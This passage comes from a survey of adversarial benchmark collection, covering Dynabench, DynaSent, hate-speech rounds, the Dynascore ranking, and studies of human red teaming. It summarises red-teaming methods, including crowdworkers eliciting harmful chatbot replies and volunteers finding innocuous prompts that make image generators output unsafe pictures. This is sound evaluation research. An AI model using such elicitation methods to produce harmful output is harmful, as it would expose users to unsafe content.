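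The researchers varied how the software chose which questions to suggest. It could offer the questions that the generator rated most probable, those the target model was least sure about, or those on which the target model's answer overlapped least with the highlighted answer. They tried 20 combinations and collected 2,000 validated questions with each. The table lists six of these combinations, and its last column gives the working time per confirmed model error.

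| What the worker had | Median time per question | vMER | Time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target model, no assistant | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 192 min |
| Target model, no assistant | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 81 min |
| Target model, suggested questions the model did badly on | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 21 min |
| Target model, suggested answers and the most probable questions | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 16 min |
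| Target model, suggested answers and questions the model did badly on | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 11 min |
| The same, with a generator also trained on ordinary questions | 56.3 s | 9.53% | 13 min |

Bartolo and colleagues report a 37.4% speed-up and a fivefold rise in the validated model error rate (vMER), but from different versions of their system. The fastest workers received the most probable questions, while the highest vMER, 9.53%, came from a version that saved only about five seconds per question. Suggested questions without suggested answers saved little or no time for workers trying to fool the target model. When workers had no model to fool, the most probable suggested questions alone cut the median time from 57.2 to 37.5 seconds.

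In another version, workers didn't face the target model or earn a bonus for fooling it, but the software still offered them questions on which that model had done badly. Their vMER was 4.02%, more than double the 1.86% of workers who tried to fool the model without help. The choice of suggestions therefore mattered more than the workers' own efforts to find a weakness. With this help, software does much of the searching, and the worker's main contribution is to judge whether a question is fair and repair it if it isn't. That judgement matters more than before because the software tends to suggest questions where the target model's answer differs from the highlighted one, which can happen because the model is wrong or because the generated question is nonsense.

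Workers requested fewer than one suggestion per question on average, even when the assistant also supplied the answer, so they must have written some questions without help.

### When there is no single right answer

Whether a chatbot's reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, unlike the answer to a quiz question, which other people can check. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two replies from the assistant and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The researchers collected 38,961 conversations with models of three sizes and four types, and workers did not know which model they were talking to. By their own ratings, the workers succeeded about 35% of the time.

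To see whether others would agree, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the original worker and the three reviewers together, kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced each rating to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original worker. They describe this as poor to fair agreement.

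Kappa needs careful interpretation, because the validators in *Models in the Loop* reached only 0.46 on questions that do have right answers. That is close to the reviewers' 0.49, but the two figures can reflect quite different rates of agreement. For illustration, suppose validators call 90% of questions valid and reviewers call a third of conversations successful. Two validators would then agree 82% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.46 means that they actually agree on about 90% of questions. Two reviewers would agree about 56% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.49 means that they actually agree on only about 77% of conversations.

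Ganguli and colleagues kept disputed conversations, along with the workers' ratings, and added an automatic score from a model trained on the workers' choices between replies. Larger models were no harder to attack according to the workers' ratings, but on the automatic score, models trained with human feedback became clearly harder to attack as they grew. As the researchers point out, those models had been trained to do well on that score, so their training accounts for part of the improvement.

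### Adversarial Nibbler

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public contest on Dynabench in which volunteers looked for harmless-looking requests that led image generators to produce unsafe pictures. People can disagree about whether a picture is unsafe, and other people had to confirm the volunteers' judgments. The volunteers competed for places on a leaderboard and the chance to publish at a workshop. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried the system and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of request and image. One participant supplied more than a third of all submissions.

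On Dynabench, participants normally check each other's examples. Quaye and colleagues thought it unethical to require volunteers to look at disturbing images, so they instead hired 14 professional raters trained in safety work. Five raters judged each submission. One item in ten had a known answer, and the raters matched it 92% of the time for images and 82% for the written requests. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who found the request safe and the image unsafe, so a submission that divided the raters still earned partial credit. The organisers multiplied the total by a score for variety, so repeating one trick earned fewer points.

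The table compares the kinds of harm participants reported with those raters saw. The raters' columns cover images across the whole collection, so their counts can be higher than the participants' figure.

| Kind of harm | Participants | At least 1 rater | At least 2 raters | At least 3 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 792 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 267 | 214 |
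| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 22 | 3 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 14 | 4 |

Participants and raters largely agreed about nudity but not about stereotypes, which participants reported in 407 images and a majority of raters saw in only three. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people recognise stereotypes from their own background and experience, and they acknowledge that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Participants may also have applied the label too freely, though the scoring gave them no reason to choose it over another kind of harm. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a majority vote, which works well for inference, would have removed almost every report of stereotyping from this collection. Quaye and colleagues instead published the counts at each level of agreement.

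Later studies also find that agreement depends on what raters judge. *Rating the Raters* (2026) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. Among people rating comments for signs of hate speech, alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.81 depending on the question, and was 0.66 on whether a comment was hate speech at all. Language models doing the same rating agreed with each other more than people did on nine of the ten questions. This doesn't prove the models were accurate, since models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), raters disagreed most often about whether a reply was a refusal or a harmless answer, which matters little for safety. But for one of the four models, more than 20% of ratings also conflicted at the severe end of the scale.

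### Experts, crowds and the people affected

Kiela and colleagues predicted in 2021 that expert linguists would fool models much more often than crowdworkers and would become essential as models improved, but they gave no data for this. The quiz writers' work is the best evidence here that skilled authors can write questions that are hard for a model and fair to people. But they produced only 1,213 questions, compared with ANLI's 169,000 examples.

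Subject knowledge matters for checking tests as well as writing them. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked the assistant for dangerous technical information, and Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether those workers could tell a correct answer from a made-up one. The researchers also found gaps in what the crowd's 38,961 conversations covered. Nobody had tested the models' ability to write code, and the researchers' own informal tests had turned up kinds of failure that the crowd had missed. They suggested bringing in outside specialists.

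Experts are not necessarily better judges of harm, though. Nibbler's raters had professional training and did well on the items with known answers, but they rarely confirmed a stereotype. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) drew on interviews with people who do red teaming and found no agreed standards for choosing annotators or designing human evaluations. Some interviewees hired crowdworkers to check their results, and others relied on students or colleagues.

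The available figures support a further objection, that few testers resemble the people a model's errors would harm. Only 115 of Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers answered a survey about themselves. Of those, 94 were white, ten were Black and one was Hispanic. None was under 25, and nearly two-thirds had a college degree, about twice the share in the US population. Quaye and colleagues estimate from website traffic that 57.5% of Nibbler's participants were in North America and almost none in Africa. They have since begun recruiting in sub-Saharan Africa.

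It is harder to say how much this changes the results. Anthropic's data were anonymous and Nibbler collected no personal details, so neither project could compare what different groups found. One experiment with AdaTest compared testers from different political groups. Two other studies offer indirect evidence. In *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026), agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.785 in the US English group but 0.533 when the study included raters in a Mexican Spanish group. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) used language models as the testers and found that the choice of tester could change which of several target models looked fairest.

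Recruiting more varied writers would solve only part of the problem. If the validators all come from one background and decide by majority vote, they can still reject errors that only the new writers could recognise.

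## Dynabench, the public platform for collecting examples

Dynabench is an open-source website that gives teams what they need to collect examples that fool a model: a web page for writers, a running model that answers within seconds, and a way to send the results to validators. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* announced the platform on 24 September 2020 and argued that how easily people fool a model is a better indicator of its quality than a score on a fixed test set.

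### One example, from web page to dataset

According to Facebook AI, a volunteer goes to the website, picks a task and clicks "Create Examples". In sentiment analysis, for example, the volunteer might try to write a negative sentence that the model labels positive or neutral. The page offers a sentence to start from, "The team did a great job," which the volunteer could change to "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted." Both sentences come from Dynabench's instructions for the task.

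The website sends the new sentence to a server that runs the target model. Kiela and colleagues used TorchServe, a program that keeps the model loaded so that it can return predictions immediately. The server returns a probability for each label, which the page displays. If "positive" has the highest probability, the sentence counts as a claimed error. If "negative" does, the volunteer can see how close the attempt came and try again.

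An "inspect model" option shows how much each token (a word or part of a word) contributed to the prediction. The software calculates this with integrated gradients, a method that moves from a blank input to the real sentence in small steps and adds up how strongly the model's score responds to each token along the way. In this case the option might highlight "great", which would give the volunteer an idea for the next attempt but wouldn't explain why "unwanted" had so little effect.

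The volunteer can then explain why the label is correct and why the model may have failed. Other people check the sentence's label under "Validate Examples". Confirmed errors count towards the validated model error rate (vMER). Kiela and colleagues planned to publish all the data in anonymised form, so anyone could use it to test models or train stronger ones for the next round.

Paid crowdworkers also use Dynabench, through an open-source program called Mephisto that connects Amazon Mechanical Turk to Dynabench's servers. Their sentences go to the same model as those of volunteers, who compete for a place on a public leaderboard. The organisers of each task decide how much to pay crowdworkers.

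### Four tasks and their error rates

Dynabench started with four tasks, all in English. Kiela and colleagues published these totals in 2021:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | vMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

They took these rates as clear evidence that NLP was "far from solved". They warned against comparing tasks because the interfaces and target models differed, but the writers and the rules for judging the models' answers differed too. Trained analysts wrote the hate speech examples, while crowdworkers wrote most of the others. A hate speech model chooses between two labels and a sentiment model among three, while software judges a question-answering model by how much its answer overlaps with the writer's.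 The high rate for hate speech could therefore mean that the task was hard for models or that its writers were good at fooling them.

Like ANLI's, the rates for the other three tasks are hard to reconcile with the original datasets. Most of the question-answering examples appear to be the 36,000 from *Beat the AI*, all of which had fooled a model, so it is unclear what 33.74% is a share of. *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) gives a fooling rate of about 19% for a round with exactly 19,975 sentiment examples. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports 36.6% for the same 41,255 hate speech entries.

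The sentiment figures may differ because validators could label a sentence "mixed", which the model could not predict. A majority of validators did so for 3,334 examples, or 16.7% of the total. Counting all of these as model errors would raise the error rate from 19% to about 36%, close to the published 35%. Neither team explains the difference for hate speech.

### DynaSent: editing real reviews

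Potts and colleagues started with existing sentences from Yelp, a website where customers review restaurants and other businesses. They classified these with a RoBERTa model trained on standard sentiment datasets. Half of the sentences they selected were ones the model classified as positive from one-star reviews or negative from five-star reviews. Since an angry review can contain a kind sentence, five crowdworkers labelled each sentence separately. For 47% of the sentences, a majority chose positive, negative or neutral and the model had predicted a different label.

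The researchers trained a second model on these sentences and the older data. It scored 81.4 out of 100 on the first round's test set, on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms for each label. The estimated human score was 88.0, and the first model had scored 33.3, the same as guessing, because the researchers had selected the test sentences to produce that result. The second model did worse than the first on two of three older test sets. On Yelp reviews, for example, it scored 73.1 and the first model scored 79.7.

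Crowdworkers on Dynabench then tried to fool this second model. They earned $0.30 per task and another $0.30 if validators confirmed that they had succeeded. They had ten attempts, and those who claimed a success needed two on average. In a pilot, some workers started from a Yelp sentence that they could edit, while others wrote from scratch.

Many of the workers who wrote from scratch used the same trick of reporting someone else's opinion and then denying it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong", and dozens of their examples followed this pattern. Workers given a starting sentence wrote longer sentences with a more varied vocabulary, closer in both respects to real reviews. Some changed only a few words and others rewrote most of the sentence, but almost nobody copied it or ignored it completely. Potts and colleagues therefore gave everyone a starting sentence from then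 on, and kept the pilot sentences written from scratch out of the test set.

In the small samples that the pilot compared, editing produced more natural and varied sentences. Potts and colleagues do not report whether editing also fooled the model more often or produced better training data.

The paper gives three reasons why only about 19% of the second-round examples fooled the model. The model was harder to fool than the first-round model, some workers misunderstood the goal and submitted sentences that the model handled correctly, and many workers wrote sentences with mixed sentiment. For example, four of the five validators labelled "The place was somewhat good and not well" as mixed. Such sentences exploit a gap in the list of labels more than a weakness in the model.

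The second-round test set has 720 sentences, each with a label that at least four of five validators agreed on. The estimated human score is 90.0. The live model scored 33.3, again because the researchers had chosen the sentences to produce that score. The older first model scored 56.8 on the same sentences. The live model scored lower because of this selection, not because it was worse at sentiment analysis in general.

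Validation also exposed a problem in an older fixed test set, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is the source of SST-2 in GLUE and includes a neutral category in its full version. When Potts and colleagues had five workers relabel its development set, a majority chose neutral for only 44 of the 229 sentences that the treebank labels neutral. The workers judged many of the rest to be positive, negative or mixed. Low scores on the neutral category can therefore result from the labels as well as from a model's mistakes.

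### Four rounds of hate speech

To collect hate speech examples, Vidgen and colleagues hired 20 annotators and paid them £16 an hour, so nobody earned more by claiming the model had made an error. The annotators had a half-day training session, daily meetings, and two experts on online hate to answer their questions. More than half had been targets of online abuse.

The first target model was a RoBERTa model trained on 11 public datasets containing about 469,000 entries. After each round, the researchers added the new entries to the training data and trained another model. The instructions also changed from round to round:

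- In round 1, annotators tried any approach they could think of.
- In round 2, the researchers suggested particular kinds of difficult entry, such as hateful statements in positive language, deliberate misspellings, and harmless uses of a word that can also name a group, as in "the black cat".
- In round 3, annotators looked at real hateful content online and wrote substantially altered versions of it.
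- In round 4, each annotator concentrated on one group and studied the forums where people attacked it.

From round 2 onwards, half of the entries were perturbations, existing entries that an annotator had changed just enough to reverse the label. An entry calling Muslims a threat to Britain could become "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". An annotator could also redirect an insult from an ethnic group to the local council. If a group's name appears in both hateful and harmless versions of a sentence, a model can't rely on the name alone to guess the label. Perturbations therefore counter the kind of annotation artifact that Gururangan and colleagues found in inference data.

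| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
| Entries that fooled the target model | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | not reported | 0.815 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| First target model's score on the round's test set | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| Last target model's score on the round's test set | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

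The error rate halved over the four rounds, but most of the decline came between rounds 1 and 2, when the task changed as well as the model. In round 1, annotators wrote every entry against the live model. Later rounds also included perturbations, which annotators wrote without seeing the model's answers, and this may have lowered the error rates. But Vidgen and colleagues think the rates understate the models' improvement, because the annotators also became more skilled.

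The scores in the last two rows are easier to interpret because both models were tested on the same entries. The round 4 test set is the fairest comparison because neither model had trained on data from that round. The last target model scored 76.0 on it, compared with 60.9 for the first.

Annotators agreed less often after round 2, when they began to imitate real online hate. The share of hateful entries that attacked a group indirectly rose from 15% in round 2 to 29% in round 4. These entries are harder for people to judge, and the models misclassified 46.4% of them over the last three rounds, compared with 18.2% of threats. Experts settled disputed cases and reviewed between 760 and about 1,000 entries in each round.

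Despite their training, some annotators in round 2 wrote the same sentence repeatedly, changing only the group it mentioned, partly to cover every group and partly to exploit a weakness they had found in the model. The researchers banned this. Models also scored well on entries by annotators whose work was in the training data but much lower on entries by other annotators, so the researchers took about half of each test set from people who had written none of the training data.

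As an outside check, Vidgen and colleagues used HateCheck, a fixed set of 3,728 entries in the style of CheckList, with 29 tests for particular kinds of hateful and harmless statements. The first target model classified 60% of the entries correctly. The last classified 95% of the hateful entries and 93% of the harmless ones correctly, for the overall 94% that Kiela and colleagues report. Google's Perspective, the best of the four systems that HateCheck's creators had tested, scored 77% overall, with 90% on the hateful entries but only 48% on the harmless ones.

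This is good evidence that the rounds removed many known weaknesses, but HateCheck was not completely independent. The suggestions that annotators received in round 2 covered many of the same weaknesses, and 21 entries matched HateCheck sentences apart from punctuation and capital letters. As Vidgen and colleagues point out, passing HateCheck shows only that a model lacks the weaknesses that HateCheck tests for.

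### Dynatask and the problem of free text

Adding a task to Dynabench originally took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that replaces this work with a short configuration file. Facebook AI announced the system in September 2021.

For natural language inference, the file lists two texts, the premise and the hypothesis, and three possible labels. It also requires the model to return a label and its probabilities. The software uses this description to build the pages for writing and validating examples and the tools for uploading models. The writer's page includes the correct label, so the software removes that label before sending the example to the model. The file can also contain instructions for writers and rules for ranking uploaded models.

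After getting an administrator's approval, a researcher uploads the file and the source passages, plus at least one model if writers are to test their examples live. The researcher also recruits and pays the writers, decides how many validators must agree, and can start a new round with different passages or models.

Researchers could now set up tasks in which the model generates its own answer, but this makes it harder to decide whether the writer has fooled it. For a classification task, the software only has to compare two labels. But if a model is asked what the cat in a photograph is lying on, it might answer "couch" when the writer has entered "sofa". An exact comparison would count this as an error, and so would the word-overlap measure from *Beat the AI*, because the two answers share no words. Longer outputs are even harder to judge, since two good summaries of an article can use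 quite different words.

Dynatask offers both kinds of automatic comparison, and a third option in which the writer judges whether the model was right. This option works for any kind of output, but it removes the independent comparison between the writer's label and the model's. Writers who earn a bonus for each error also have a reason to reject good answers. Validators then have to judge the model's output as well as the writer's example, as the paid raters did in *Adversarial Nibbler*.

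Another solution, which Kiela and colleagues suggested in 2021, is to make the task multiple choice by giving the model one good answer and several plausible bad ones. This restores a clear right answer, but it tests whether a model can recognise good text, which may be easier than producing it.

### Later tasks and the move to MLCommons

By 2022, Thrush and colleagues counted 24 tasks on Dynabench, including private ones, with 559,229 examples and 436,922 validations. The number of examples had roughly doubled since the 2021 table. New projects collected questions about images, hateful messages that used emoji, and Quizbowl questions.

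In some later projects, researchers also used Dynabench as a general benchmarking service, with nobody writing examples against a live model. For a translation competition covering more than 10,000 language pairs, teams from companies including Microsoft and Huawei uploaded their models, and Dynabench scored them. In an image-labelling task, participants uploaded training data, and the platform trained models on it and compared the results.

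Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its speed tests of machine-learning hardware. Kiela and colleagues' original code repository now links contributors to the MLCommons version. When it took over, MLCommons reported more than 1,800 registered users. Thrush and colleagues had counted 5,595 crowdworkers, so most people who wrote examples probably came through paid marketplaces and never registered.

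*Adversarial Nibbler* ran on the platform in 2023. MLCommons then merged its Dynabench group with DataPerf, a project that runs competitions to improve datasets, and kept Dynabench to host the competitions. In mid-2025, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* listed plans to add three Dynabench tasks a year, possibly including a major one on safety, and to change the platform to support experiments with large language models. The group was still looking for a "sustainable funding model". It is unclear whether the group carried out these plans, or whether anyone is still collecting examples on Dynabench in 2026.

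## Dynaboard and the Dynascore for ranking models

Each new round of adversarial examples produces a test set that older models have not been tested on. Leaderboards like GLUE's collect only a model's predictions, which can't be used to score it on new inputs. A model from 2019 therefore has no score on examples from 2021 unless someone finds it, gets it running and tests it again. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes an addition to Dynabench that stores the model itself and can run it on any dataset at any time, an approach the paper calls evaluation as a service.

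### Uploading the model

Researchers prepare a model with a tool called Dynalab by writing code that accepts inputs in the task's format and returns predictions. For a BERT sentiment model, this takes about ten lines. Dynalab relies on Docker, according to Facebook Research's instructions. Docker bundles a program with the software it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine.

Dynaboard runs every uploaded model on its own servers, with the same data and virtual hardware. It uses the same copy of a model for every test, so a team can't train several copies and report the best result on each dataset. If researchers later invent a better metric, they can apply it to old models. Visitors can type their own inputs into any uploaded model, and the best models can become target models for the next round.

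Only some of the datasets count towards the ranking. For sentiment analysis, these are DynaSent and a three-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, while results on Amazon and Yelp reviews appear separately. The adversarial selection of DynaSent's examples can distort a ranking.

### The five metrics

Performance is the usual score for the task, such as accuracy or F1. Ma and colleagues hoped leaderboards could eventually use the validated model error rate (vMER) instead.

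Throughput is the number of examples the model processes per second. Dynaboard initially measured it on CPUs, one example at a time. Memory is the average number of gigabytes the model uses while running. Because lower memory use is better, the software subtracts this figure from the maximum available (16 GB in the paper) and ranks models on the result, called "memory saved".

To measure fairness, the software replaces names and gendered words in the test inputs and checks whether the model's predictions change. "James" might become "Jamal", and "sister" might become "brother". The names come mainly from a list compiled from US mortgage applications, sorted into four groups: Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic and white. A separate program looks for well-known names so that the restaurant Red Robin doesn't become "Red Kayla".

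Some replacements are still ungrammatical. Facebook AI's launch announcement, *Dynaboard* (2021), gives the example of "this cat is his" becoming "this cat is her". Others change the correct answer. In one inference example, the passage was about the medical risks of not breastfeeding at night, and the software changed the hypothesis from "Mothers should nurse at night" to "Fathers should nurse at night". Ma and colleagues found problems of this kind in three of 122 sentences they checked. In hate speech detection, the replacements can also turn abuse of women into abuse of men, which the training data did not cover. Ma and colleagues conclude that a low fairness score is a sign of a problem, but a high score does not prove that a model is fair.

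Robustness is measured in the same way, but the changes are typing and spelling errors, altered punctuation or capitals, contractions, and misread characters like those in scanned text. A model should still label "baaaad restuarant" as negative. The score is the percentage of predictions that stay the same.

The fairness and robustness metrics reward consistent answers, whether or not they are right. The comparison included a "majority baseline", which always returns the most common label in the training data. It scores a perfect 100 on both metrics because its answer never changes.

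### Exchange rates between metrics

Dynaboard ranks models by a single number, so it has to combine measurements in gigabytes, examples per second and percentages. One standard method is to calculate how many standard deviations each value lies from the mean, then average the results. Ma and colleagues rejected this method because extreme values influence it too much. On natural language inference, for example, it would rank T5, a Google model that uses a lot of memory, below the majority baseline, even though T5 scored 67.16 on performance and the baseline scored 32.41.

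The Dynascore borrows the idea of an indifference curve from economics. The curve connects all the combinations of two goods that a person finds equally attractive. Suppose a user is equally happy with a model that scores 80 and saves 10 GB of memory and one that scores 82 and saves 9 GB. This user would give up 1 GB for two points of performance, a marginal rate of substitution (MRS) of 0.5 GB per point. Dividing memory saved by 0.5 converts it into points of performance, so each gigabyte is worth two points.

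Dynaboard has no data on what users would actually give up, so it estimates the rate from the models on the leaderboard. It sorts them by performance and compares each model with the next one down. For a metric M and neighbouring models A and B:

MRS = |M(A) − M(B)| / |performance(A) − performance(B)|

The average of these ratios is the average marginal rate of substitution (AMRS). The Dynascore divides each metric by its AMRS, multiplies the result by a weight and adds everything up:

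Dynascore = sum of (weight × metric / AMRS)

Performance is already in the right units, so its AMRS is 1. Performance has a default weight of 0.5, and the other four metrics have 0.125 each. Ma and colleagues avoided equal weights because these would favour tiny, fast models that perform badly.

The method treats all the models as if they lay on one indifference curve. This is possible only if the better-performing model of each pair is worse on the other metric, since anyone would prefer a model that is better on both. In the sentiment results, however, RoBERTa beats T5 by 0.54 points of performance and also processes 1.83 more examples per second. Ma and colleagues therefore imagine a model that performs like T5 but processes 1.83 more examples per second than RoBERTa. They assume that users would like it exactly as much as RoBERTa, which gives a ratio of 1.83/0.54, or 3.39. The sentiment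 ranking uses 24 comparisons, 11 of which depend on this assumption.

### The sentiment ranking step by step

These are the published results for sentiment analysis. FastText is a much simpler and faster text classifier than the five models at the top.

| Model | Performance | Throughput | Memory used (GB) | Fairness | Robustness | Dynascore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.07 | 7.50 | 4.80 | 94.08 | 79.21 | 71.31 |
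| RoBERTa | 73.74 | 8.95 | 4.14 | 93.87 | 77.81 | 70.11 |
| T5 | 73.20 | 7.12 | 9.06 | 93.44 | 77.99 | 69.32 |
| ALBERT | 70.61 | 10.24 | 2.04 | 93.34 | 78.44 | 68.73 |
| BERT | 68.71 | 8.83 | 6.04 | 93.49 | 72.75 | 66.81 |
| Majority baseline | 35.93 | 35.14 | 1.07 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 57.94 |
| FastText | 53.32 | 32.54 | 1.69 | 78.52 | 65.82 | 57.39 |

The paper doesn't print the exchange rates, but anyone can recalculate them from the rounded figures above. For throughput, the six comparisons are:

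| Neighbours by performance | Performance gap | Throughput gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa and RoBERTa | 2.33 | 1.45 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa and T5 | 0.54 | 1.83 | 3.39 |
| T5 and ALBERT | 2.59 | 3.12 | 1.20 |
| ALBERT and BERT | 1.90 | 1.41 | 0.74 |
| BERT and FastText | 15.39 | 23.71 | 1.54 |
| FastText and majority baseline | 17.39 | 2.60 | 0.15 |

The ratios add up to about 7.65 and average about 1.27, so 1.27 examples per second count as one point of performance before weighting. Nearly half the total comes from RoBERTa and T5, because their performance is so close that the calculation divides by a very small number.

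The same procedure for the other metrics gives DeBERTa's score:

| Metric | DeBERTa's value | AMRS | Value in points | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 76.07 | 1 | 76.1 | 0.5 | 38.0 |
| Throughput | 7.50 | 1.27 | 5.9 | 0.125 | 0.7 |
| Memory saved | 11.20 | 2.42 | 4.6 | 0.125 | 0.6 |
| Fairness | 94.08 | 0.54 | 175.7 | 0.125 | 22.0 |
| Robustness | 79.21 | 1.09 | 72.9 | 0.125 | 9.1 |

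DeBERTa's total is 70.4, about 0.9 below the published 71.31. The totals for the other six models are also about 0.9 too low, which suggests that the published scores used a higher memory limit than the stated 16 GB. With a limit of 32 GB, DeBERTa's score would be 71.26. The question-answering results also suggest a higher limit, since they include a model that used 25.30 GB. The limit doesn't affect the ranking, because raising it adds the same amount to every score.

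Fairness contributes 22 points to DeBERTa's score, but almost the same amount to the scores of the other four leading models. The difference in fairness between DeBERTa and BERT is worth only 0.14 points. Most neighbouring models have similar fairness scores, so the AMRS is low, and dividing by it makes the fairness contribution large for every model. In hate speech detection, where the AMRS for fairness is higher, the same weight adds only about 3.5 points to DeBERTa's score. Ma and colleagues warn against comparing Dynascores between tasks for reasons like this.

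Speed and memory have little effect on the ranking under the default weights. Performance has four times the weight of any other metric, so a model needs to process about five more examples per second, or save nearly 10 GB, to make up for one lost point of performance. Across all four tasks, the Dynascore ranks the models in almost the same order as performance alone. It reverses only two neighbouring pairs: T5 and BERT in hate speech detection, where their performance differs by 0.01, and FastText and the majority baseline in sentiment analysis. T5 ranks lower than it does on SuperGLUE. Ma and colleagues attribute this to its low speed and high memory use, but ranking by performance alone would have put it in almost the same places.

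The reversal of FastText and the majority baseline is harder to defend. FastText gains 8.7 points over the baseline from performance, but the baseline gains 5.0 points from fairness and 3.9 from robustness, plus a little from speed and memory. The baseline therefore ranks higher, even though FastText performs 17 points better. Ma and colleagues explain that FastText's extra accuracy does not make up for its sensitivity to changes in the review, but the baseline is insensitive only because it doesn't use the review at all.

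### Changing the weights, or the models

Visitors to the leaderboard can change the weights, and the ranking updates immediately. In one example, Ma and colleagues divided the weight between performance, throughput and memory, and FastText rose from last place to third, overtaking T5. FastText performs about 20 points worse than T5, but is more than four times as fast and uses less than a fifth of the memory. Weights of one-third each reproduce the example's published scores for the top four models to within 0.1.

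That the ranking responds to users' priorities is intended. It also responds to which other models are on the leaderboard, as recalculating the example without T5 demonstrates:

| Model | Default weights | One-third each | One-third each, without T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| T5 | 3 | 5 | – |
| ALBERT | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| BERT | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Majority baseline | 6 | 7 | 2 |
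| FastText | 7 | 3 | 1 |

T5 is worse than DeBERTa on all five metrics, so it should not affect a choice among the other six models. But under some weights, removing it drops DeBERTa from first place to fifth and lifts the majority baseline from last to second. T5 nearly ties with RoBERTa on performance while using much more memory, so removing it raises the value of each gigabyte saved from 0.41 to 1.48 points of performance, before weighting. It also roughly doubles the effect of speed. Under the default weights, which give speed and memory little influence, removing T5 does not change the order of the other models.

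Near ties are hard to rank because small differences in performance are often due to chance. Dynaboard ignores performance gaps below a threshold of 0.0001, mainly to avoid dividing by zero. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that many test sets are too small for a difference of 0.01 or even 0.1 to be statistically significant, and that a different threshold could change the ranking. They kept the threshold fixed because one that adapted to each dataset might confuse users.

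The hate speech results come close to the limit. T5 and BERT differ by 0.01 points. If the software had counted this gap, their difference in memory would have produced a ratio of 725 GB per point, and DeBERTa's Dynascore would have been about 43. The published score is 48.31, so the software must have ignored this pair.

A more basic objection is that the AMRS is meant to estimate what users would give up, but it is calculated from differences between the models researchers happened to build and upload. A user might value memory far more than these differences suggest, or not at all. Ma and colleagues reply that the default rates are only a starting point for users to adjust. This is a reasonable answer for someone who knows what they want and checks the ranking once, but the ranking still isn't stable, because a user's weights multiply the same estimated rates, which change whenever someone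 adds a model. They acknowledge that a Dynascore has meaning only in relation to the other models on the leaderboard, and ask anyone who reports one to give the dataset, the weights and the date.

### Alternatives to a single score

*Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2022) applied the Dynascore to search systems, using accuracy, response time and the cost of a million queries. On Microsoft's MS MARCO dataset, versions of the neural system ColBERTv2 ranked first when accuracy had the most weight. Another neural system, BT-SPLADE-L, generally ranked first when cost and speed had much more weight. BM25, an older keyword method, ranked first only when accuracy had almost no weight.

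They tentatively recommended the Dynascore because it ranks every model, but they also described two simpler methods. A leaderboard can set a maximum cost or response time and rank the models that meet it by accuracy, or set a minimum accuracy and rank by cost. Adding another model would not change the order of the existing ones under either method. A minimum accuracy also suits Ma and colleagues' own example of an engineer looking for the fastest and smallest model that is 80% accurate.

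A leaderboard can also avoid trading one metric against another by grouping models into Pareto fronts. A model belongs to the first front if no other model is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. In the sentiment results, only T5 and BERT fall outside the first front, so five models tie for first place, including the majority baseline. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) defends such fronts but acknowledges that they become crowded when there are many metrics and few systems, and that a system can enter the first front by doing well on a single metric.

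None of these methods helps if the leaderboard omits a resource that matters. Dynaboard measures the resources needed to run a finished model, but not those needed to train it. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) argues that search leaderboards should count training resources too, because developers often have to retrain search models as the data change.

### Models behind paid interfaces

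Dynaboard needs a copy of the model, but the companies behind most of the leading models in 2026 keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Outsiders can still measure performance, fairness and robustness from the model's answers alone, though they have to pay for each query. They can't measure memory use, and any speed measurement would also depend on the provider's hardware and network connection.

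Researchers can test an old model on new data only while its provider keeps it available. HELM, a Stanford project that compares language models on many tasks and metrics, stopped adding new evaluations to its leaderboards on 1 June 2026. Its *Maintenance Mode Policy* warns that many of its tests and models depend on outside interfaces, which may change, and that providers may withdraw models.

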